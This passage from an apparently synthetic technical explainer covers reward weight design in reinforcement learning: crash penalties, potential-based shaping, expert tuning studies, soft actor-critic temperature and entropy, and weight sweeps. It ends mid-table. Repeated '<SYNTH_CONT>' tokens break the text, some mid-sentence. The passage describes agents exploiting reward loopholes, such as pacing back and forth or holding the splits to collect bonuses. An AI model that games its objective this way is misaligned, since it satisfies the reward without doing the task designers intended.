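So p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successes per crash. With a route of about 20 metres, driving beats waiting if the car covers more than 0.11 kilometres per crash.

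The only other reward to pass the preference test gives a policy that crashes once every 1.02 kilometres the same score as a parked car. It was the most cautious of the nine rewards, yet that crash rate is about 2,000 times that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but its formula yields about −2,342, and the published distance follows from the second figure.)

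These numbers depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues had to guess some route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which they say should not be judged by road-safety standards. They also left out discounting because they consider it part of the learning method, not the task. An agent that trains with γ = 0.99 gives less weight to distant progress, so it could rank the three drives differently. But the gap between 1 kilometre and normal human driving is so large that better guesses probably wouldn't close it.

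The corridor robot fails the same check after its repair. With a crash penalty of 40, a crash halfway earns 5 − 12.5 − 40 = −47.5 and p is 0.54, so attempting the crossing scores better than standing still even if 46 per cent of attempts end in a crash. If the designer can accept only one crash per 1,000 crossings, the penalty has to be about 15,000.

An agent crashes constantly early in training, so such a large penalty could teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues accept this risk but regard it as a problem for the training method to solve. They suggest using a curriculum like ANYmal's to raise the collision weight to its true value during training, so that the final reward still represents the task correctly.

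### Shaping terms that leave the optimum alone

Reward shaping means adding terms that guide learning, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. These terms are tempting because the outcomes that matter, such as arriving, may happen too rarely to learn from. But they can also change which policy is best. For example, if a robot gets a reward of 1 for each metre it moves towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, it can keep collecting reward by going back and forth forever.

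Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose we add this term to the reward with weight w. Over an episode, the additions are

w[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + wγ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + wγ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

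Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the two terms cancel. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the sum is −wΦ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same for any w.

In the corridor, the potential could be the number of metres covered. Ignoring discounting, the robot gains w for each metre forward, loses w for each metre back, and loses whatever remains of those gains when the episode ends. The term therefore adds up to zero whether the robot crosses, crashes halfway or stands still. The progress term in the earlier example has no final deduction, so a robot that crashes halfway keeps 5 points. That makes the term part of the task, and its weight needs the same scrutiny as the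 others.

If the designer leaves γ out of the formula while the agent discounts, the agent in effect receives a reward of (1 − γ)Φ per step in a state with potential Φ. Nine metres down the corridor, with γ = 0.99 and w = 1, that is 0.09 per step. This exceeds the time penalty of 0.05, so the robot has a reason to loiter near the end.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added term can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the environment. Skalse and colleagues later extended the result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, which works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

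Potential-based shaping can still change what an agent learns in a limited time. Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates include the potential. Whether the shaping helps or hurts therefore depends on how good a guide the potential is.

Suppose the potential measures straight-line distance to the goal and gives a high value to a dead end. With w = 1, the agent might initially overestimate the dead end's value by 10. If each visit removes a tenth of the error, the agent needs 22 visits to bring it below 1. With w = 100, the initial error is 1,000 and the agent needs 66 visits. Both agents eventually learn the same policy, but if training stops after 30 visits, only the first agent's error is below 1.

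Robotics researchers seldom use potential-based rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests them on a running humanoid, notes that earlier studies reported faster learning, but mostly in grid worlds or other simple systems. Most successful robots have relied on direct shaping terms, whose weights do affect the optimal policy.

### How experts tune weights

Most designers choose weights by training an agent, watching it and adjusting the weights. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had judged the reward by watching the trained agent, and seven had changed it to close a loophole they had seen an agent exploit.

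Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent has 200 steps. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10 per cent chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

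They first trained agents on 5,196 such rewards using Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action. They ranked the rewards by the true score the agents collected during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the two rankings using a correlation, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
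|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

PPO, A2C and DDQN are deep reinforcement learning algorithms. So a reward that worked well in one setting was little more likely than any other to work well in another. The most extreme examples probably exaggerate the effect. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs each. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a much smaller but still large difference. The score also covers all of training, so it measures both how fast an agent learns and how well it performs at the end.

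They then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. 97 per cent of participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

Only 47 per cent of participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy was right in every layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards were valid, so many errors appeared only when the two were far apart. Booth and colleagues traced most of the errors to participants rating how good each state was and using the ratings as rewards. Participants did this in 83 per cent of the sessions, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

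One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The optimal policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking of states looks sensible. Roughly, if food and water are nine steps apart, walking to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, about ten steps of eating earn 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses about 9. The trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while staying at the water earns 0.3 per step.

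Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a designer tunes a reward to one algorithm so closely that it does badly with others. They retrained each participant's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one algorithm. This could happen easily, since each participant had several discarded rewards and three algorithms to compare. But some losses were very large. When one participant replaced a reward of [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] with [−5, 15, 5, 100], the DDQN score fell from 138,092 to 1,031. Most of that change was in scale, which would matter little if only the optimal policy counted.

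Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that states the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second freely and judge every agent by the first.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests that some weights are easy to choose once the reward has the right terms. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained 517 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Their rewards combined a penalty for distance from the target, a bonus for completing the task and sometimes a penalty for effort.

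In a button-pressing task without the effort penalty, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100 per cent, though large bonuses slowed learning. Varying the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference to success. The effort weight mattered more, as values of 2 or more tended to reduce success. Above 10, with three of the four effort formulas, the arm either could not do the task or could press only the nearest button.

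The best size for the bonus depended on how often the arm could earn it. A bonus of 8 worked well for pressing buttons, where the arm could earn it ten times per episode, for a total of 80. In a tracking task, the arm earned the bonus on every step that its finger stayed on a moving target. At 20 steps per second, a bonus of 8 could add up to 1,600 in ten seconds. That bonus made tracking worse, while bonuses between 0.125 and 1 worked well.

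Based on these results, Selder and colleagues recommend starting with a term that guides the arm to the target, then adding a completion bonus, and adding an effort penalty only if the movement is unstable. They tested this approach on two new tasks. In one, a typing agent reached an error rate below 10 per cent in 2 million steps, where earlier work had needed 5 million and a staged curriculum. They trained some combinations only once, so the evidence for those is weaker.

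Choosing many weights at once remains hard. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The participants watched 15 pairs of clips, saw which landing an expert preferred in each pair, and adjusted the weights until satisfied. Five saw the return of each clip under their current weights. The other six also saw a score for how well those returns matched the expert's preferences, which is similar to Knox and colleagues' test of preference order. An earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), had asked practitioners only to choose between finished rewards.

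The first group adjusted the weights an average of 50 times, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20 per cent of the time. The group with the score averaged 44 adjustments, and their agents landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time. Agents trained with the simulator's default weights did so 100 per cent of the time. With so few participants, one person can change an average a great deal. The first group's mean and standard error match those of one complete success and four complete failures.

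Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains agents on it and revises the code. In one round on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight reward functions, and the policies trained on them had success rates from 0 to 89 per cent. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the reward functions were weighted sums and the models mainly adjusted the coefficients. The researchers tested 30 refinements to the process, and only four clearly helped.

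## Reward scale and entropy in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) weights its randomness bonus by a temperature, α (alpha). A designer who balances progress against jerk in SAC is therefore also balancing both against randomness.

### How the method works

Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state. It is the average of −log π(a|s) over the actions the policy takes, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and log is the natural logarithm. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, while one that always chooses the same action has an entropy of zero.

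For continuous actions, such as a motor command between −1 and 1, π is a probability density and its entropy can be negative. A uniform distribution over the whole range has an entropy of 0.69, and a uniform distribution over a fifth of the range has an entropy of −0.92.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, train a policy to maximise the expected sum, over all steps, of

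r + α × (entropy of the policy in the current state)

The values of states and actions then include future entropy as well as future reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V(s′))

V(s) = average over actions of [Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)]

Q is the soft action value and V is the soft value. A state has a high soft value if the agent can collect a lot of reward from there, or if it can act randomly there and in the states that follow without losing much reward.

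To find the best policy in one state, suppose there are only two actions, with values Q₁ and Q₂, and the agent takes the first with probability p. The soft value is

pQ₁ + (1 − p)Q₂ − α[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = (Q₁ − Q₂)/α

The left side is the log-odds of the first action. With more than two actions, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), by the same reasoning.

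The algorithm approximates this policy by repeating three steps:

1. Sample an action from the current policy, carry it out, and store the state, action, reward and next state.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps. For each one, sample an action a′ in the next state s′ and move the critic's estimate of Q towards r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]. If the episode ended there, the target is just r.
3. Adjust the policy so that its action probabilities come closer to exp(Q/α).

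In practice, SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. The policy network usually outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for each action dimension. SAC then samples an action from these curves and squashes it into the allowed range.

### How temperature softens a switch

The log-odds formula shows how strongly a small difference in value affects behaviour. Here are the results for two actions whose values differ by 0.1:

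| Temperature α | Odds for the better action | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

At α = 1 the agent barely distinguishes the two actions, and at α = 0.01 it almost never takes the worse one.

A weight change works through the same formula. If a designer raises the weight on term i by δ, the log-odds of action 1 over action 2 shift by

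δ × (difference between the actions on term i)/α

This is exact for a single decision. Over many steps it holds only for small changes, because the new weight also changes how the agent acts after the first action.

Suppose the walking robot from the earlier four-policy example chooses a gait once per episode using this rule. Gait A is fast and rough, gait B is slower and smooth, and they differ by 5 in jerk. A scores higher than B when the jerk weight is below 0.6. Raising the weight from 0.59 to 0.61 shifts the log-odds by 0.02 × 5/α. At α = 0.1 the shift is 1, which moves the odds from 1.6 to 1 for A to 1.6 to 1 for B. At α = 0.001 the shift is 100, and the robot goes from almost always choosing A to almost always choosing B. The temperature changes the width of the transition but leaves the switch point at 0.6.

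Xu's result that entropy smooths out abrupt policy changes takes the form of a bound. If two rewards differ by at most e at every state and action, the probability that the optimal policy assigns to any set of actions in a state changes by at most

e/(2α(1 − γ))

The proof has two steps. First, a reward change of e changes the soft action values by at most e/(1 − γ), the same bound as for ordinary values. Second, turning these values into probabilities with exp(Q/α) multiplies the change by at most 1/(2α).

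For a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward change of 0.001, the bound is 0.05 at α = 1 and 0.5 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01 it is 5, which is too large to be informative because a probability can't change by more than 1. An agent with a low temperature can therefore change its behaviour sharply in response to a small change in weights, even though the change in behaviour is continuous.

A higher temperature makes the agent choose worse actions more often. With a jerk weight of 1, the best of the four gaits is B, which scores 4. At α = 1, the robot chooses B only 66 per cent of the time, and its average score is about 3.5. It stands still in about 1 per cent of episodes. For n possible actions, the loss in expected return is at most α log n/(1 − γ), so halving the temperature halves this limit but doubles Xu's bound on sensitivity.

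Two features of practical SAC weaken the smoothing. First, the policy network outputs a bell curve, which has only one peak, so if exp(Q/α) has two separate peaks, the network can fit only one of them well. A small change in the reward could then move the policy from one peak to the other. Second, users often switch off the randomness after training. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues evaluated their agents using the mean action in each state and found that this usually gave a higher return. The mean of a trained policy can shift more abruptly than Xu's bound implies, because the bound applies to the exact optimal probabilities.

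### Tuning the scale by hand

Dividing the SAC objective by the temperature α leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and turns each step's reward into r/α plus the entropy. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing α by that constant. For example, a reward of 100r with α = 1 produces the same optimal policy as a reward of r with α = 0.01.

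Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues used this equivalence to fix α at 1 and tune the reward scale for each task instead. They reported that SAC was "particularly sensitive to the scaling of the reward signal", and demonstrated this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When the scale was too small, the agent chose actions almost uniformly at random and failed to exploit the reward. When it was too large, the agent learned quickly at first, but its policy became almost deterministic too early and got stuck in a poor solution.

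These are the scales they chose:

| Simulated robot | Action dimensions | Reward scale | Equivalent α at scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Ant | 8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Humanoid (OpenAI Gym) | 17 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Humanoid (rllab) | 21 | 10 | 0.1 |

The same scale, 5, worked for four of the six tasks. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues soon tested a range of scales on HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and a simulated Minitaur. The three benchmark robots did well at scales between about 1 and 10, but the Minitaur needed a scale roughly a hundred times larger. The researchers concluded that the benchmarks were more alike than they looked, so a setting that worked on all of them might not carry over to a new robot.

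A rough calculation suggests why the Minitaur was different. Its policy has eight action dimensions, so at α = 1, completely random actions earn an entropy bonus of 8 × 0.69, or about 5.5, per step. The physical robot earned only 0.0064 per step for distance. If the simulated robot earned a similar amount, the reward for walking would have been tiny compared with the bonus for random movement until the reward scale reached the hundreds.

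### Automatic temperature

Tuning the scale by hand is difficult on a physical robot because it requires many more samples. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues estimate that searching for a good temperature on the simulated Minitaur amounted to collecting ten times as many samples. Action values also usually grow as the policy improves, so a fixed temperature α allows less and less randomness during training.

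Their solution was to let the designer specify how random the policy should be and have the algorithm find the temperature. The problem becomes

maximise the expected return, subject to an average entropy of at least H

where H is the target entropy. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the agent can be precise where a mistake would be costly and more random elsewhere.

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to multiply it by a factor, α, and add it to the objective:

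r + α × (entropy − H)

For a fixed α, the part −αH is a constant, so the best policy is the same as in ordinary SAC. The algorithm then updates the temperature in the direction that enforces the constraint:

α ← α − λ × (current entropy − H)

where λ is a small learning rate. If the policy is more random than the target, α falls and the task reward counts for more. If it is less random, α rises. The algorithm alternates single updates of the critics, the policy and the temperature. This gives no guarantee of reaching the best solution, though Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues found that it worked well.

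"Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications" sets the target entropy to −1 per action dimension, which is −8 for the Minitaur. This is the entropy of a uniform distribution over about 18 per cent of each action's range. With this rule, SAC matched or beat the hand-tuned version on four benchmarks, with five runs per method. The same settings worked on the simulated Minitaur, and the range of good target entropies was nearly the same for every robot tested.

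With automatic temperature adjustment, the optimal policy does not depend on a common reward scale. If the designer multiplies every weight by 10, the same policy is still the best of those that meet the entropy target. The temperature α also rises tenfold, so Q/α stays the same.

The ratios between weights matter as much as before, but changing the weight on one term can now also affect how reliably the agent pursues another. Suppose a robot spends half its time in open space and half near a wall, with two possible actions in each place. The smoother action is worth 0.1 more than the alternative in open space, and the safer action is worth 0.1 more near the wall. With a target average entropy of 0.3, α settles at about 0.043 and the robot takes the better action 91 per cent of the time in both places.

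Suppose the designer multiplies the crash weight by 100, so the safer action near the wall is worth 10 more. The robot then takes that action almost every time, and its entropy there drops to nearly zero. Its entropy in open space has to rise to 0.6 to keep the average at 0.3. The temperature therefore increases to about 0.11, and the robot takes the smoother action there only 71 per cent of the time, although neither the smoothness weight nor the smoothness term has changed.

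Reward scale can still matter during training, because the temperature, α, takes time to adjust. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues train log α using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0003. Adam's steps are about as large as its learning rate, so cutting α a hundredfold takes roughly 15,000 updates. Until then, the temperature is too high for an agent with small rewards.

The target entropy also depends on the units of the action. If an engineer doubles the numerical range of an action, the entropy of the same physical behaviour rises by log 2, or 0.69, per dimension. A target of −1 then requires more precise movements than before.

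SAC systems from 2026 still contain such settings. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the entropy target during training from −1 to −1.9 per action dimension, so that the agent explores early and acts more precisely later. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline, uses a target of −1.8 and stops the temperature α from falling below 0.018. A floor like this makes the agent's behaviour depend on reward scale again. If the rewards are so small that the right temperature would be 0.002, the agent remains too random.

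*OASIS* (2026), on mobile robot navigation, multiplies the reward by a constant even though it also adapts the temperature. In theory the constant doesn't change the final optimum, but it can still help or hurt training because it changes the scale of the values the critics learn and how far the initial temperature is from the right one.

### When entropy outweighs the task

As well as adding noise to a good policy, a high temperature can lead the agent to a worse part of the task, because entropy counts towards the value of future states. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a problem small enough to solve by hand.

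The agent makes two choices, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the good state, a second choice within 0.1 of zero earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every choice earns −1. The right plan is to go to the good state and then choose a number near zero.

The soft value of a state under its best policy is α log of the integral of exp(Q/α) over all actions. In the good state, the safe interval has a width of 0.2, and the actions that earn −20 contribute almost nothing. In the bad state, all actions are equally good and the width is 2. The soft values are therefore

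V(good) ≈ 1 + α log 0.2 = 1 − 1.61α

V(bad) = −1 + α log 2 = −1 + 0.69α

At α = 1 they are −0.609 and −0.307. Discounting by 0.99 gives −0.603 and −0.304, the figures that Zhang and colleagues report. SAC therefore assigns the bad state a higher value, although going there yields a reward of −1 instead of 1. The bad state allows complete freedom of action, and at this temperature that freedom outweighs the 2 points of lost reward.

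The two values are equal when 2 = α log 10, which gives a switch point at α ≈ 0.87. Here are the soft values at several temperatures:

| α | Good state | Bad state | Higher soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | Bad |
| 0.87 | −0.40 | −0.40 | Nearly tied |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | Good |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 | Good |

Since reward scale is the inverse of temperature, multiplying all three rewards by 1.16 while keeping α at 1 also moves the preference to the good state, even though the ratios between the rewards stay the same. Changing only the bad state's reward from −1 to −1.31 has the same effect. Changing the −20 reward to −200 has practically no effect, because an agent in the good state already avoids the actions that earn it.

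At α = 1, the exact optimal policy would go to the bad state only about 57 per cent of the time. The SAC agent that Zhang and colleagues trained did worse, centring its policy on the actions that lead there. Its bell-curve policy explains part of the difference. To stay safely inside the narrow interval, the curve has to be less random than an even spread across it, so the good state looks worse than it does in the exact calculation. PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

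Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding intermediate states to any task with continuous actions can create such a trap. The added states can make the optimal SAC policy in a chosen state take any form while leaving the ordinary optimal policy unchanged. The theorem doesn't establish how often real tasks contain such traps, so the researchers looked for them in simulated control problems.

PPO did better than SAC at guiding a vehicle along a curved path at high speed, keeping a quadrotor on a straight line by controlling its four rotors separately, and controlling a four-legged robot. On the quadrotor, SAC learned quickly with simplified dynamics but failed with realistic ones.

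To find the cause, they trained a second critic on the same experience but left entropy out of its values. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, this plain critic identified a small range of actions that would brake and steer it back. The soft critic gave high values to a broad range of other actions, and the SAC policy steered the vehicle further off course.

They then built SAC-AdaEnt, which compares the two critics in each state and trains the policy with the plain critic where the two disagree strongly. The following table gives each method's mean return and standard deviation. Higher returns are better, so −248 is better than −475.

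| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Automatic temperature had a better average on the vehicle but a worse one on the quadrotor and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. This is plausible, because a single temperature for all states can't be both low enough for a critical moment and high enough everywhere else. Most of these differences are small relative to the spread between runs, though the quadrotor result for SAC-AdaEnt is the clearest. The comparison includes only one fixed temperature, so ordinary SAC might have performed well with a lower one.

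Entropy can also help an agent escape a poor solution. SAC did better than PPO on Hopper, where it learned to lean forward while the plain critic still rated that as a bad move. Leaning forward later led to higher rewards. In another task, an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal worth 500 points. Moving straight ahead brought it closer to the goal at first, and PPO stayed in front of the wall as its actions became less random. SAC kept trying a wider range of moves and found a way round.

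The simulated Minitaur shows a similar benefit. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues report that many runs in this task get stuck on diving forward, which earns some distance before the robot falls, and that their method escaped this by keeping its entropy high. Their final policy also withstood sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons, compared with 130 for the best PPO policy from 1,000 training runs. Haarnoja and colleagues suspect that entropy explains the gap, but they did not test its effect separately from the other differences between the algorithms.

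### Taking entropy out of the value estimates

SAC uses entropy to keep the policy from becoming too certain in the current state and to add a bonus to the estimated value of future states. Only the bonus makes the bad state attractive in the two-choice problem. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) tested SAC without this bonus in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*

The simplest version, SACLite, leaves entropy out of the critic's target but still trains the policy towards exp(Q/α). In the two-choice problem, the good and bad states would then have values of about 1 and −1, so even at α = 1 the agent would choose the good state with odds of about 7 to 1. A second version, SACZero, keeps the entropy bonus but subtracts its running average, so that the mean bonus is roughly zero.

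The entropy bonus is most harmful when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, because the bonus stops when the episode ends. Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation. They illustrate it with a chain of five positions, where the agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the far end. At α = 0.2, random actions earn an entropy bonus of 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.14 per step. The agent gains about 0.09 for each step it stays in the chain, so it has no incentive to finish.

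In nine runs with α fixed at 0.2, SAC made almost no progress, while SACLite and SACZero both learned the task. With automatic temperature tuning, SAC eventually succeeded every time but learned more slowly. When Yu and colleagues changed the chain so that reaching the end no longer stopped the episode, all three versions did equally well.

After about a million steps of training with SAC, a simulated two-legged walker began doing the splits and staying there until the time limit, which let it collect entropy bonuses without risking a fall. The bonus soon faded as the temperature dropped, but the walker was still doing the splits at two million steps.

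Later in training, the effect can reverse. A target of −1 per action dimension makes the average entropy negative, so the bonus becomes a penalty for every step the agent survives. In the previous section, the corridor robot with a crash penalty of 20 earned −15 for crossing and −21 for crashing after 20 steps, so crossing was better. If the robot has two action dimensions, an average entropy of −2 and a temperature of 0.02, it loses another 0.04 per step. Crossing takes 500 steps and now earns −35, while crashing earns −21.8, so crashing is optimal again. A crash penalty of 40 would still prevent this. Designers who use SAC should therefore include α × entropy as an extra line when they calculate effective weights.

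Yu and colleagues compared the three versions on a wide range of standard tasks:

- On two of four tasks with a robot arm, SACLite did much better than SAC. These tasks have no early endings, so reward inflation can't be the whole explanation.
- On four standard locomotion tasks, all three versions performed about equally well.
- On eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, SACLite was much better on three and about the same on the rest.
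- On six navigation tasks with a safety limit, SAC learned more slowly on some and was still breaking the limit at the end of training on others. SACLite and SACZero met the limit on all six.

The last group is closest to the problem of choosing reward weights. In it, an algorithm was already adjusting the safety weight during training, so the critics were learning from a changing reward. Yu and colleagues suggest that a changing entropy bonus made this harder.

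They also tested whether SACLite loses the robustness that people associate with entropy by adding an obstacle to a navigation task after training. SAC earned an average return of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68. These results show no sign of lost robustness, but one small task isn't enough to be sure.

SACLite makes it easier to compare reward weights because its critics estimate only the reward the designer wrote. The designer still needs to set the reward scale or temperature, since the policy depends on Q/α.

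### SAC with thousands of simulated robots

Many robotics teams now train policies in thousands of simulations at once, usually with PPO. SAC has tended to do worse in this setting, possibly because designers had tuned the reward weights for PPO. *Bridging the Gap* tested SAC on seven legged robots walking over rough ground, using 8,192 parallel simulations and the unchanged PPO reward weights.

SAC matched PPO on the five four-legged types and on two humanoids it did better. The researchers achieved this by changing four other parts of the training:

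- They set each action's range from the limits of the robot's joints. Ranges that are far too wide make SAC's first random movements erratic.
- They started with small random movements around the robot's default pose.
- They distinguished falls from time limits. If a simulation stops only because time has run out, the critic still counts the value of what would have come next.
- They let the critic learn from five steps of reward at a time, so that news of a fall spreads faster to earlier actions.

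So the old weights were good enough for SAC once the other training settings suited it. A designer whose SAC agent fails on a reward that works with PPO should check these settings before changing any weights.

The researchers found that adjusting the temperature α automatically improved both stability and final performance, but the temperature still needed some care. They started α at 0.001, far below the value of 1 in early SAC code, and gave the humanoids a different target entropy from the four-legged robots. Their learning rate for the temperature was only 0.00002. If they used Adam, α could change by a factor of only about 25 during a full run of 160,000 updates. Multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 would therefore probably change the result, even with automatic adjustment.

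Results also varied more between runs than with PPO, and training took longer in real time. On the Unitree G1, one of the humanoids, some policies earned high returns but moved unnaturally. The researchers suggest that the reward may need revision there, since a better temperature can't add a preference for natural movement that is missing from the reward terms.

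## Testing how much a trained agent depends on its weights

A designer can find out how much a policy depends on its reward weights by running a sweep, which means changing the weights, training new agents and comparing the results. Rescoring a finished policy under new weights takes only arithmetic, but the designer has to retrain to see whether the agent learns something different.

### How to run a sweep

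1. Train several agents on the current weights, changing only the random seed, which is the number that determines the random choices made in training. The spread of results shows how much agents differ when the weights don't.
2. Choose a wide range for each weight, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 times its current value, and include zero.
3. Vary one weight at a time, with several seeds per setting.
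4. Vary several weights together.
5. Keep the role of entropy the same throughout.
6. For every run, record the component returns, the success rate, the causes of failure and the average entropy, and watch the agent.
7. Where behaviour changes, add intermediate weights and more seeds.

Total reward is a poor measure of the outcome because it depends on the weights as well as the behaviour. In the four-policy example, the smooth gait B scores 5.5 at a jerk weight of 0.5 and 4 at a weight of 1. A graph of total reward would show a drop of more than a quarter, even though the robot walks the same way. Component returns and success rates don't have this problem.

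Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations that fail. Suppose the corridor robot from the section on first weights has a crash penalty of 20 and a time penalty of 0.05 per step:

| Crash penalty | Time penalty | Return for crossing | Return for crashing after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | −15 | −21 |
| 15 | 0.05 | −15 | −16 |
| 20 | 0.06 | −20 | −21.2 |
| 15 | 0.06 | −20 | −16.2 |

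Crossing remains better than crashing after either change alone, but crashing becomes better when both are made together. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since three weights with five values each make 125 settings. Because only the ratios between weights affect the ordinary optimum, a designer can instead fix one weight as a reference and test random combinations of the rest.

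Step 5 matters for soft actor-critic (SAC) with a fixed temperature. Suppose the temperature α is 0.1 and two actions differ only by 0.1 in progress. The agent is 2.7 times as likely to choose the better action with a progress weight of 1, and 7.4 times as likely with a weight of 2. It becomes less random even though the choice involves no trade-off with jerk. Automatic temperature tuning with an unchanged entropy target largely avoids this. With a fixed temperature, the designer can adjust α until the average entropy matches that of the original agents.

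A useful control is to multiply all the weights by the same number. If behaviour changes, the cause is the reward scale, since the ratios between the weights stayed the same. The control is worth running even for algorithms without an entropy bonus. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) varied the reward scale for DDPG, an older actor-critic method. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent failed to learn when they multiplied the reward by less than 0.01, though the effect of scale was inconsistent across tasks and network designs.

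### A sweep on a skidding car

In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, Lee and Kong (2025) trained a SAC-based controller to recover a simulated car from a skid. The car enters a slippery three-lane road at 70 kilometres per hour, and a sideways force knocks its rear wheels out of line. Up to two obstacles stand 30 to 70 metres ahead. A run succeeds if the car regains its grip and keeps it for five seconds without spinning, leaving the road or hitting anything.

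The reward has three weighted terms and one unweighted term:

- Safety scores the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero at 5 metres.
- Progress is the distance covered along the original path, in metres.
- The auxiliary term adds four scores, each between −1 and 1, for staying near the original lane, accelerating gently, keeping the slip angle small and steering slowly.
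- The terminal reward is 50 for success and −50 for failure.

Lee and Kong raised and lowered each of the three weights by half and retrained the controller. They tested the original policy on 500 random episodes and each new policy on 100.

| Setting | Safety weight | Progress weight | Auxiliary weight | Success rate | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
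| Original | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 81.8% | | |
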